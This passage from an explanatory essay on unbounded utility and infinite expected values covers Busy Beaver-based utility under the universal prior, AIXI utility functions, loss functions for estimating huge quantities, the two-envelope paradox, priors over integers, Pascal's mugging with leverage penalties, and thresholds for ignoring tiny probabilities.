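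Tadaki's general theorem shows that the expected value is still infinite after flattening K(n) with a slow-growing computable function, such as the inverse Ackermann function. K(n) is uncomputable but not especially flat. For most numbers it is close to the number of binary digits, and it is much lower only for numbers with unusually short descriptions.

We need a function that stays low for all numbers up to the next Busy Beaver value. Let b(n) be the smallest k for which BB(k) is at least n. This is the inverse-googological utility function for BB, except that it rounds up. b(n) is also the smallest value K takes at n or any larger number. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes the same function as the greatest non-decreasing lower bound of K.

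Under the universal prior, the expected value of b(n) is finite. To show this, we need an upper limit on the probability of the numbers above BB(k). Let Ω be the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n. This is a version of a number Gregory Chaitin introduced, and *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) describes it as the probability that a program made of random bits halts. The proof uses a program that contains the first j binary digits of Ω.

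1. It runs all other programs in parallel. Whenever one of them prints a number, it updates a running total of the weights 2^(−K(n)), using the shortest program found so far for each number. The total rises towards Ω.
2. It stops when the total reaches the value given by the j digits. This always happens eventually, and less than 2⁻ʲ of Ω is then still missing.
3. It prints N, the largest number that has appeared so far. None of the numbers above N has contributed to the total yet, so all their weight is in the missing part, and together they weigh less than 2⁻ʲ.

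This program needs j bits for the digits, about 2 log₂ j bits to specify how many digits there are, and a constant number of bits, c, for everything else. So N is at most BB(k) by the definition of BB, where k = j + 2 log₂ j + c. The numbers above BB(k) therefore have a total weight of less than 2⁻ʲ, which equals 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᶜ × j². This is at most a constant times k²/2ᵏ.

Andreev (2017) proves an equivalent limit by a slightly different argument in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*. He does not discuss utility, so the calculation below is new and not a published theorem.

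b(n) is greater than k exactly when n is greater than BB(k), so the expected value of b(n) is the sum of the probabilities that n is greater than BB(k), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each term after the first is at most a constant times k²/2ᵏ. The series 1/2 + 4/4 + 9/8 + 16/16 + … adds up to 6, so the expected value is finite.

Utility can grow somewhat faster than b(n) and still have a finite expectation. For 1.9^b(n), the terms are at most a constant times k² × 0.95ᵏ, so their sum is finite. But 2^b(n) grows too fast. Whenever BB(k) is larger than BB(k − 1), the number BB(k) has utility 2ᵏ and weight at least 2⁻ᵏ, so it adds at least 1 to the expectation. This happens for infinitely many k because BB is unbounded.

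| Utility of n | Computable? | Expected utility under the universal prior |
|---|---|---|
| n | yes | infinite |
| Inverse Ackermann function of n | yes | infinite |
| K(n) | no | infinite |
| Inverse Ackermann function of K(n) | no | infinite |
| 2^b(n) | no | infinite |
| 1.9^b(n) | no | finite |
| b(n) | no | finite |

An agent with utility b(n) also has finite expected utility in every gamble over numbers if a program can compute the gamble's probabilities, because the universal prior gives each possible prize at least a fixed fraction of its probability in the gamble. Menger's construction still works for this agent in principle, with prizes BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, and so on (up to a constant in the argument of BB), but no program could compute these prizes.

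The agent is still reckless in the sense of Beckstead and Thomas, because its utility is unbounded. Finite expected utilities let the agent compare its options, but they do not limit how small a chance of success it will accept.

Like the inverse of Busy Beaver that counts states, b is uncomputable, so the agent cannot in general calculate the utilities it has to compare. It could estimate b(n) from above, lowering its estimate whenever it found a shorter program that prints a number of at least n. But it could not in general know whether an even shorter one would eventually finish. So b is useful for locating the threshold, but no agent could apply it directly.

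If the prior is computable, some computable, unbounded utility function is flat enough to keep expected utility finite. For example, if utility rises by 1 at each of the numbers N(k) from earlier, expected utility is at most about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. An agent could get a computable prior by limiting how long each program may run. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) studies priors of this kind and shows that their entropy is still infinite, so utility equal to the length of the shortest program is not flat enough even with a time limit. The drawback of this solution is that an agent with a different time limit may need a different utility function, although what it values has not changed.

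### Utility functions for AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a universal prior over environments. In the standard version, later rewards count for less, so the total is bounded and de Blanc's theorem does not apply. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a more general utility function that can depend on the agent's entire history of actions and perceptions.

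They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. Continuity here means that distant events matter less and less. For any history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps lie within a range that shrinks towards a single value as n grows.

A bound alone would not guarantee an optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at time t, and nothing otherwise. Waiting one more step is always better, as with the EverBetter Wine. Utility stays below 1, but it is not continuous, because it approaches 1 as the agent waits longer yet is 0 if the agent waits forever.

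The theorem does not cover any unbounded utility function either. Wyeth and Hutter do not say so, but it follows from their assumption that each step has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions. Suppose that utilities had no upper limit. Because there are finitely many possible first steps, utilities would have no upper limit even among the histories that share some particular first step. The same would be true among those that also share some second step, and so on. These steps form an infinite history, and however many of them we fix, the histories that begin with them still have unbounded utilities. The utility function therefore cannot be continuous, as the theorem requires. In the lamp example, histories in which the lamp goes out after a million days or a googol days begin in the same way as the history in which it burns forever, but their utilities are far from that history's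 utility of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter also consider programs in a universal prior that stop producing perceptions after a while. No algorithm can remove all of these in advance, so the probabilities of the next perception can add up to less than one. The agent can treat the missing probability as a chance of death and assign utilities to histories that end, or it can treat it as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst continuation.

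The two readings, death and ignorance, can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a ½ chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ. If ending means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, and always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If ending means ignorance, and every possible reward is either 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 at each step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it is the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter leave this last calculation to the reader.

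Assuming the worst has a computational advantage. If utility is never negative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. But if utility is unbounded, the value may be infinite even when the agent assumes the worst. De Blanc's environments never stop producing perceptions, so the agent has no missing continuation to assume the worst about, and each environment still contributes in full to the value.

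## How should one estimate a quantity that may be enormous?

Under the universal prior and many simpler ones, the mean of an unknown whole number is infinite, yet someone who has to state one estimate must still pick a finite number. We can treat this as a decision in which the estimator names a number x, then learns the true value N and suffers a loss that depends on both. If we count the loss as negative utility, an estimator whose loss has no upper limit has unbounded utility, and may regret every estimate just as Armstrong's player regretted every number.

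Let N be 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These are the prizes and probabilities of the St. Petersburg gamble, so the mean of N is infinite. N is 2 half the time and at least 4 the other half, so any value from 2 to 4 is a median. The base-2 logarithm of N is k, which has a mean of 2, as we found for the player with logarithmic utility.

### Why the loss matters

People often ask for a "best estimate" without saying how errors will be scored. To show why this is a problem, Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process and gave the correct mean each day, another always said 5, and a third always said 0.05. The first did best on squared error, the third did slightly better than the others on absolute error, and the second did best when Gneiting measured each error as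 a share of the forecast. He concludes that a forecaster needs to know either the loss function or which feature of the distribution to report, such as its mean or median.

Squared error, (x − N)², is the most common loss in academic work, according to Gneiting's survey of journals. Under this loss, the best estimate is the mean, if the mean is finite. In our example, every estimate has infinite expected loss, and comparing two estimates by the expected difference between their losses does not help. Naming 8 instead of 4 changes the loss by 48 − 8N, which has an expected value of −∞. So 8 is infinitely better than 4, although it is closer to N only a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, 16 is infinitely better than 8, and so on without end.

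### Comparing differences

Absolute error, the distance between x and N, also has infinite expected value for every estimate. But here the expected difference in error between two estimates is finite, because moving the estimate by 4 changes its distance from N by at most 4.

If we raise the estimate from 2 to 4, the error grows by 2 when N is 2 and shrinks by 2 otherwise. Each happens half the time, so the two estimates have the same average error. Raising the estimate from 4 to 8 adds 4 to the error with probability ¾ and removes 4 with probability ¼, so the average error rises by 2. An estimate below 2 is always worse than 2. The best estimates are therefore the medians, which are all the values from 2 to 4.

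Valadier (2014), in *Quantiles as minimizers*, subtracts the absolute value of the quantity N from the absolute error of each estimate. This compares the estimate's error with the error of estimating 0. For every probability distribution, the expected value of this difference exists, and the medians are exactly the estimates that minimise it. Relative expectation theory applies the same use of differences to choices in general.

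Valadier extends the result to other quantiles, which are the best estimates when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Suppose someone is stockpiling for an emergency of unknown size N, and each unit of shortage is 99 times as bad as a unit of surplus. They should raise the estimate as long as the probability that N is higher exceeds 1 in 100. N is above 64 with probability 1/64 and above 128 with probability 1/128, so they should choose 128. The estimate here grows roughly in proportion to how bad a shortage is relative to a surplus. If a shortage were a million times as bad, the estimate would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

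Another option is to square the error in the logarithm, so that guessing half the true number is as bad as guessing twice the true number. The best estimate is then 4, because its logarithm equals the mean of log₂ N, which is 2. The expected loss is finite (also 2), so there is no need to compare differences.

### From powers to towers

Now replace 2ᵏ by 2↑↑k, a power tower of k twos, and keep the probabilities. The possible values are 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 and so on. N is still 2 half the time and at least 4 otherwise, so the medians stay where they were. The mean of log₂ N is now

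1/2 + 2/4 + 4/8 + 16/16 + 65,536/32 + …,

which is infinite. Squared error in the logarithm has become as useless as squared error in N was before. The table adds three other losses that Gneiting discusses.

| Loss | Best estimate if N = 2ᵏ | Best estimate if N = 2↑↑k |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | none | none |
| Absolute error | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Absolute error, with underestimates costing 99 times as much | 128 | 2↑↑7 |
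| Squared error in the logarithm | 4 | none |
| Absolute error divided by N | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute error divided by the estimate | none | none |
| 0 if the estimate is within a factor of two of N, otherwise 1 | 4 | 2 to 4 |

Where the table has "none", a larger estimate is always infinitely better, so the estimator's regret is infinite whatever number they name. Whether this happens depends on how much a larger estimate reduces the error when N is very large. Naming 8 instead of 4 reduces the absolute error by at most 4, however large N is. It reduces the squared error by 8N − 48, which has an infinite expected value whenever the mean of N is infinite. It reduces the squared error in the logarithm by 2 log₂ N − 5. The expected value of that reduction is −1 for the powers, so 4 is the better estimate, but it is infinite for the towers.

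A flatter scale can make squared error usable for a particular prior. If we square the error in the height of the tower, the best height is 2 and the estimate is 4 again. But Menger's construction gives every unbounded function of N an infinite mean under some prior, so the new scale also fails for some priors. Absolute error never has this problem, even when shortages are weighted more heavily by a fixed factor. A bounded loss, such as the one in the last row, always has a finite expected value, and regret cannot exceed the bound.

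Regret can also push estimates down. In Gneiting's simulation, the price was often so close to zero that the mean of its reciprocal was infinite. As a result, when he divided the absolute error by the true price, a smaller positive forecast was always better, and a forecaster would regret any positive number they chose because they could have chosen a smaller one.

We shouldn't choose absolute error just because it gives an answer, since a loss function should describe how bad errors actually are. If we replaced the towers from k = 3 onwards with Busy Beaver numbers, the medians would still be 2 to 4, which is little use to someone whose main worry is the chance of an enormous N. The 99% quantile would change, but it still ignores everything with a probability below 1%.

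### Priors for an integer of unknown size

So far we have simply assumed the probabilities. What prior should someone use who has no idea how large a whole number is?

One suggestion, associated with the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, is to weight each N by 1/N. This prior is scale-invariant, meaning that the weight of a range depends only on the ratio between its ends. The numbers from 1,000 to 2,000 get a total weight of about 0.69, and so do those from a million to two million. But there are infinitely many doublings, so the total weight is infinite and we cannot turn the weights into probabilities.

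If we cut the prior off at some maximum, that maximum largely determines the estimate. With a maximum of a googol, the median is around 10⁵⁰ and the mean about 4 × 10⁹⁷. If the maximum is a googolplex instead, the median has about half a googol digits.

If a prior's probabilities sum to one and never increase with N, they must eventually fall below any fixed positive multiple of 1/N. *Optimal Universal Coding of Integers* (2026) gives a short proof. At least n/2 whole numbers lie between n/2 and n + 1, and each is at least as probable as n + 1. So n times the probability of n + 1 is at most twice the total probability of that range, which goes to zero as n grows because the probabilities sum to one.

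The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a prior that falls only slightly faster than 1/N. Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, wanted to choose statistical models by the number of bits needed to write down the data, and so had to know how many bits an integer of unknown size takes. As *Parsimonious Inference* (2021) explains, the answer comes from encoding lengths repeatedly. The binary digits of n take about log₂ n bits. A reader also needs to know where the digits end, and stating their number takes about log₂ log₂ n more bits. That number has a length too, and so on. Adding up the positive terms gives

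log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + log₂ log₂ log₂ n + …

This sum adds up the repeated logarithms, whereas the iterated logarithm only counts them. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the prior probability of n is

1 / (2.865 × n × log₂ n × log₂ log₂ n × …),

where we keep only the factors greater than 1, and the constant 2.865 makes the probabilities add up to 1. For n = 16, the factors are 16, 4 and 2, so the probability is 1 in 2.865 × 128, or about 0.27%.

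Rissanen's prior is computable, so its tail is much thinner than that of the universal prior over programs, but it is still thick enough to make the mean infinite. *Integer Distributions* shows this for a prior built from a similar code by comparing it with the probabilities 1/(n(n + 1)). Those probabilities have an infinite mean, because multiplying each by n and adding the results gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which diverges. The code's prior is higher than these probabilities for large n, so its mean is infinite too. The same comparison works for Rissanen's formula.

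Under Rissanen's prior, N is 1 with probability 35% and 2 with probability 17%, so its median is 2, but it has about a 10% chance of exceeding a googolplex. If the loss weights underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates, the estimate lies between a tower of 11 twos and a tower of 12. Squared error gives no estimate, even when applied to the logarithm of N.

Squared error in the height of the tower does give a finite estimate. For large j, the numbers between a tower of j twos and a tower of j + 1 twos have about 69% of the total probability of the previous range, because each repetition of the logarithm multiplies the total by the natural logarithm of 2. The mean height is therefore finite. Rissanen's prior resembles our tower example, except that its probabilities shrink by 31% per storey instead of by half.

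These figures are hard to accept as anyone's real beliefs about quantities such as the number of people an accident might affect. Rissanen designed the prior to keep descriptions short, and a prior that does this well need not be a good guide to how many things there are.

### Minimax regret

Someone who distrusts every prior could try a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, which needs no prior and chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Each of the losses above is zero when the estimate is exactly N, so for each true value of N the regret equals the loss.

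Under absolute error, an estimate of 4 has a regret of N − 4 when N is greater than 4. N has no upper limit, so the largest regret is infinite. The same is true of every other estimate, so the rule ranks them all equally. This happens with any loss that grows without limit as N moves further above a fixed estimate, including squared error in the logarithm. Choosing the estimate at random does not help, because the expected loss still grows without limit as N does.

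If we know that N lies between 2 and some maximum M, the rule does give an answer. Under absolute error, it is the midpoint, (M + 2)/2, where the regret is the same whether N is 2 or M. If M is a googol, the estimate is about half a googol, even if numbers of that size are wildly improbable. The rule ignores probabilities, so the estimate depends only on the smallest and largest possible values.

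A bounded loss makes the largest regret finite, but minimizing the largest regret may still not help one choose an estimate. Suppose the loss is 0 for an estimate within a factor of two of N and 1 otherwise. Every estimate is off by more than a factor of two for some N, so every estimate has a largest regret of 1.

### Two envelopes

Infinite means also cause trouble when you choose between two unknown amounts. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, shuffles them, and hands you envelope A. You open it and find x dollars. Envelope B contains either 2x or x/2. If both are equally likely, B is worth 1.25x on average, so you should switch. But this would be true whatever you found, so it seems you should switch without looking. Someone holding B could reason the same way about A.

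The first mistake is to assume that 2x and x/2 are equally likely for every x. The philosopher David Chalmers shows in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (1994) that this would require the scale-invariant prior for the smaller amount, which gives every doubling the same weight and has an infinite total.

But Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, found priors that do add up to 1 and still make switching look better at every amount. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, describes a prior of this kind. Someone keeps tossing a coin, which lands tails with probability 2/3, until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, one envelope gets $2ⁿ and the other gets twice that.

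If you find $2, the other envelope must contain $4. If you find a larger amount x, the smaller amount is either x or x/2. The first possibility needs one more tail, so the odds are 2 to 3. Envelope B therefore contains 2x with probability 2/5 and x/2 with probability 3/5, which is worth

2/5 × 2x + 3/5 × x/2 = 1.1x.

Switching gains 10% on average for every amount above $2, and doubles your money at $2.

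The same calculation works for any prior in which each doubling of the smaller amount reduces its probability by less than half. Our first example, 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, is the boundary case, because each doubling halves the probability exactly. If the smaller amount followed that distribution, switching would gain $2 when you found $2 and break even on average when you found any other amount.

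Chalmers proves that the paradox cannot arise if the mean is finite. To see why, suppose the game starts again whenever the coin takes more than ten tosses. The largest possible amount is then $2,048, and anyone who finds it will lose $1,024 by switching. This happens about 0.44% of the time, but it costs $4.52 per game on average, which exactly cancels the gains from switching at all the smaller amounts. If we raise the limit on the number of tosses, this loss becomes rarer but its average cost per game grows. With no limit, there is no largest amount, so the loss that cancels the gains never occurs.

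A player whose utility is the logarithm of the amount avoids this problem because the mean of the logarithm is finite. This player should switch if the opened envelope contains $2 and keep any larger amount. But if one envelope contains twice as much utility as the other, instead of twice as much money, the paradox returns for any utility function that is unbounded above and can take the necessary values.

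Chalmers later decided that in his first paper he had explained the numbers but not what to do. In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers 2002), a separate St. Petersburg game determines the amount in each envelope. Whatever amount you found in A, you would want to switch to the other envelope, like Lin with her two tickets. Chalmers argues that any particular result is disappointing when the mean is infinite. It doesn't follow that you should switch before you know the result.

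The average gain from switching is undefined, because it is a sum whose positive and negative parts are both infinite. Every group of terms is a gain if we group them by the amount in A, but a loss if we group them by the amount in B. Chalmers concludes that we cannot always infer "switch" from "switch, whatever A contains", but leaves open exactly when we can. Ackermans doubts that this inference is a valid principle at all, because it compares expected values within each group, whereas ordinary dominance compares what we would get in each possible case.

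Russell and Isaacs defended this inference with their Countable Sure Thing Principle. They would agree that it leads to a contradiction here, but they blame the preferences that give a gamble infinite value. Rejecting the inference can leave you worse off. Suppose that in Ackermans' game you may switch to B for free before opening A, or for 5% of A's contents afterwards. Before opening A you have no reason to prefer B, so you may well decline. Once you have looked, you will pay the fee whatever you find, and end up with B minus the fee when you could have had B for free.

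## Can a prior make large quantities improbable enough?

The priors of the last two sections leave so much probability on enormous numbers that expected values become infinite. An agent that wants to keep an unbounded utility function could look for a prior with a tail thin enough that the products of probability and utility, in absolute value, have a finite sum. Making probabilities inversely proportional to the size of the utility keeps every product below some constant, which limits what the agent would give up for any single long shot. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a prior of roughly this kind for that reason. But the sum can still be infinite, as it is for the St. Petersburg gamble, so probability has to fall faster than utility rises.

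In everyday dealings, a prior often makes large quantities improbable enough to offset their size. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times its contents at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger promises 2,000 times the contents instead, Pascal thinks this much less likely, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

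The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal estimates a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. This probability no longer falls as the promise grows. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it, which is 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands it over.

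### Why a complexity penalty is not enough

The problem is named after an earlier version, Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The universal prior penalises this story for its complexity. The penalty is larger than the story's few English words suggest, because a program has to specify the outside world and the stranger's connection to it. If the program takes a million bits, the prior probability is about 1 in 10^301,030.

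The number of victims adds very little to the story's complexity, since a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. Multiplying even the much smaller 3↑↑↑3 by the story's probability removes only about 301,030 digits, so the expected number of deaths is still too large to write out.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this. He would give a stranger's magical powers a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸. Even with a googol lives at stake, a story that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a probability below 1 in a googol, so the expected number of lives is below one. With a googolplex lives at stake, the story would have to take about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits to have the same effect, and no plausible version of it is that complex.

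Some of his readers replied that the stranger is just as likely to kill people if the agent does pay, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, and people do what they say somewhat more often than chance. Any difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

The prior could also penalise computations that need a lot of time or memory. Yudkowsky calls this a hack, because it would change the agent's beliefs about ordinary things. Real galaxies take far more computation than lights on a painted backdrop, so the agent would have a strong reason to believe that the galaxies it sees are only painted lights.

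*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* suggests something simpler, a prior that never gives a larger number of victims more probability than a smaller one. Such a prior, like Rissanen's, must eventually fall faster than 1/N, which is enough to handle a single threat. But a prior can meet this condition and still have an infinite mean, as Rissanen's does. A prior that never rises also ignores the short description of 3↑↑↑3, which makes a world with exactly that many people simpler than a world with a typical number near it.

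### Being the one who decides

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for a 1/N penalty that does not depend on smooth priors, in a comment of 21 October 2007 on Yudkowsky's post, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. He suggested that you are unlikely to hold a special position in a world with an enormous population, even if such worlds are not themselves improbable. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, only about one person in N makes such a choice, so before looking at any evidence you should give yourself a probability of about 1/N of being that person. Letting up to ten people share the responsibility changes the penalty only by a fixed factor.

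In 2013 Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty and argued that the agent also needs the complexity penalty. With a leverage penalty alone, the possibilities of saving 3↑↑↑3 people, 3↑↑↑3 + 1 people and so on would each contribute about one expected life, and the sum would be infinite. With both penalties, a hypothesis of K bits in which you alone can save N people has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ/N. If utility equals the number of lives, its contribution is

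2⁻ᴷ/N × N = 2⁻ᴷ.

These contributions have a finite sum for the same reason that the universal prior's weights do. Yudkowsky tentatively pictures each possible world as having a fixed amount of reality, which depends on the length of its program and is divided among its inhabitants. The two penalties would match the true frequencies if reality were like this.

### How much evidence would it take?

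Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, so a prior of 1/N takes log₂ N bits to reach even odds. For N = 10¹⁰⁰ this is about 332 bits, the information in 332 coin flips. A person can easily take in that much evidence, so the penalty does not rule out having great influence. Yudkowsky considers a future containing 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 1 in 10⁶⁸. That takes 226 bits to overcome, and he thinks we get them just by seeing what only an early human would see.

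For N = 3↑↑↑3, the number of bits needed is about

1.58 × 3↑↑7,625,597,484,986,

a tower only one storey shorter than 3↑↑↑3 itself. Yudkowsky estimates that everything a human brain could take in over a century would favour one hypothesis over another by at most 10^(10²⁶) to 1, or about 3.3 × 10²⁶ bits. Long before that point, it becomes more likely that the brain's neurons have rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false experience.

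The agent must therefore disbelieve some claims no matter how clearly it sees evidence for them. In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger promises to save a googolplex people for five dollars, and the agent refuses. The sky then tears open to reveal the stranger at a keyboard with a button that will save them. The agent may accept that he comes from outside the simulation, but it remains certain that its five dollars will not save a googolplex people.

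The story continues with a physicist who discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Anyone alive today might affect whether those descendants exist, so the agent concludes the equations must be wrong. This consequence seems worse than the first. A strange sight could be a hallucination, but here the agent rejects well-confirmed physics because of how many people would benefit if it were true.

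The agent's actions may be more sensible than its beliefs. Suppose the agent sees the sky open, which it had thought a one-in-a-billion event, and the stranger's story would explain the sight. The probability that he can save 3↑↑↑3 people then rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10⁹/3↑↑↑3, and the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion. The agent pays, and would also pay if he had promised 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, because its decision depends only on the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky finds it odd to hand over money while believing the chance that it will do any good is 10⁹/3↑↑↑3.

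Yudkowsky would respond by reconsidering the prior. If something he gave almost no chance happens, he probably assigned the wrong probability. But the stranger can exploit this answer. If you would believe the stranger after seeing the sky open, and that sight is evidence of at most 10^(10²⁶) to 1, then your probability must already be at least about 1 in 10^(10²⁶). Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that easily justifies handing over five dollars. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes him incoherent. He argues that a mind with limited computing power cannot know all the implications of its assumptions, and that it should revise them only when it sees the evidence, not when it is asked to imagine it. This is a reasonable policy for a person, but it no longer relies on a prior alone to solve the problem.

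### Threats in units of disutility

Hanson's argument depends on the number of people affected. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* reports that Nick Tarleton got around this by replacing the threat to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people with a threat to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, as measured by the agent's own utility function. A single victim could suffer all of it, so the agent would no longer be an improbable exception among a vast number of people. The same difficulty arises for an agent that values paperclips, since paperclips never make decisions.

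Tarleton's version also defeats Michael Vassar's suggestion to count any number of identical lives as one. Under that rule the original threat would lose most of its force, because there cannot be 3↑↑↑↑3 distinct human beings, but the rule does not apply to a threat made in units of disutility instead of lives.

In 2013 Yudkowsky extended the leverage penalty from people to events of any kind. If one event determines what happens to N others, only a tiny fraction of all the events in that world can have such a position. This covers the paperclips. It still gives a penalty of about 1/N, and whether that suffices depends on how fast utility grows with N:

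| Utility of affecting N people or things | Contribution with both penalties | Sum over all hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Ackermann function of N | far below 2⁻ᴷ for large N | finite |
| N | 2⁻ᴷ | finite |
| N² | 2⁻ᴷ × N | infinite |
| BB(N) | 2⁻ᴷ × BB(N)/N | infinite |

For an agent with inverse Ackermann utility, the death of 3↑↑↑↑3 people has a disutility of only 5. To carry out Tarleton's threat against it, the stranger would have to kill A(3↑↑↑↑3) people, and the 1/N penalty makes that far more improbable than necessary. The Busy Beaver agent needs a penalty of about 1/BB(N), which no program can compute and which Hanson's argument doesn't justify.

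One could stipulate a penalty of 1/|U|, where U is the utility at stake, on top of the complexity penalty. The sum would then be finite for every utility function. De Blanc's second condition excludes this penalty, which would make beliefs depend on desires. Suppose two agents have the same evidence, but one's utility is N and the other's is N², where N is the number of people affected. Their probabilities that a stranger can affect a googol people would differ by a factor of a googol. Adding 100 to all of one agent's utilities would also change the penalty, and therefore the agent's beliefs, without changing its preferences.

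The post that reports Tarleton's version instead proposes changing the utility function so that an outcome with 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility has a complexity of at least that size, even though the number itself is simple. Wei Dai objected that a program could go through all possible outcomes until it found one to which your brain assigns exactly that disutility, and that this program would need only enough bits to describe your brain and the number. The post's author replied that this assumes the brain can compute its utilities, which it can't if they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and Dai agreed that his argument then fails. Even so, utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity has an infinite expected value under the universal prior, as Tadaki's result showed. The agent would need a utility function that grows more slowly, such as the inverse of Busy Beaver.

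### Large worlds and ordinary choices

The leverage penalty came up again in 2022, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published impossibility results for unbounded utilities. Nate Soares, who works in the same field, replied that the results leave room for "some sort of leverage penalty". He was unsure how to construct one, and hoped that a good account of how an agent finds itself inside a world would make it unnecessary by showing that very large gambles are less probable than their simplicity suggests.

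Christiano replied that if a world can contain one decision that affects 3↑↑↑3 people, it can also contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who all think alike and are all choosing whether to eat a sandwich. They will all make the same choice, so 3↑↑↑3 sandwiches are at stake. Suppose each kind of world has a probability of 2⁻ᶜ. With the leverage penalty, the unique decision contributes 2⁻ᶜ expected lives. The sandwich choice contributes 2⁻ᶜ × 3↑↑↑3 expected sandwiches, because facing it doesn't require an improbably special position. Soares agreed with this observation.

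The strength of this reply depends on one's decision theory. If a person counts only what their own choice causes, one sandwich is at stake, however many people are choosing in the same way. If they instead treat their choice as settling what all similar people do, 3↑↑↑3 sandwiches are at stake, and the sum still diverges despite the leverage penalty.

Christiano also thinks that the penalty is unnecessary for sensible behaviour. A world with 3↑↑↑3 people would probably contain about that many who wrongly believe that everything depends on them. If they all pay five dollars for the sake of the one who is right, the total cost grows in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so the decision is again a normal trade-off of dollars against lives.

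The main disagreement was about which beliefs are reasonable. Christiano thinks universes with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants are only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than our own, and he has never heard anyone seriously argue for certainty that the world is not giant. He gives at least a 5% chance that a civilisation could keep computing with almost no energy loss, which might multiply the number of happy lives by more than 10¹⁰⁰. He gives perhaps a 20% chance that the universe is far larger than the part we can reach. Each such possibility raises the expected number of lives, because it multiplies the number of lives by much more than its low probability discounts them, and one can keep adding more possibilities.

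Soares answered that regions we cannot reach should not affect our decisions, and that errors would eventually limit the computing. He finds the prospect of an endlessly growing gamble suspicious, and would worry about 3↑↑↑3 people only once he had the kind of evidence we now have for influence over 10⁵⁰. This is good practical advice, but to defend a prior with it, we would need a reason to give the larger worlds a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 in advance, and Soares says he has only guesses about what that reason might be.

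Christiano adds that even a prior that made large quantities improbable enough would not show that the underlying preferences are reasonable. In the same way, if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, learning that B can never happen does not make those preferences reasonable.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent can also keep its beliefs unchanged but ignore, when making decisions, every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended this view, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) examines several versions of it. If the threshold is one in a million, at most a million outcomes can reach it, so the sum is finite whatever their utilities. A St. Petersburg ticket is then worth $19, because the probability that the game ends on the twentieth flip is just below the threshold.

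*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) tries to derive the threshold from the usual long-run case for expected utility, which is that over many gambles the average result will probably be close to the expected one. Suppose you accept one deal per second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion deals, and each has a 1 in 10²¹ chance of success. The chance that none succeeds is 0.999999999998, so a lifetime is too short for the average to approach the expected result. The post therefore suggests ignoring events that you should expect to happen less than once in your life, but acknowledges that this would mean not wearing a seat belt. A lower threshold avoids that problem, but someone would have to choose it instead of deriving it from the long-run argument.

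Kosonen agrees that the long-run argument for maximising expected utility fails for such gambles. In her example, Satan offers humanity a coin flip every fifty years. Heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of agony. Over 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is 1 in a googolplex. Accepting every offer is worth about a thousand happy planets in expectation, but refusing is almost certain to turn out better. The example undermines that one argument for maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show that a threshold is the right replacement.

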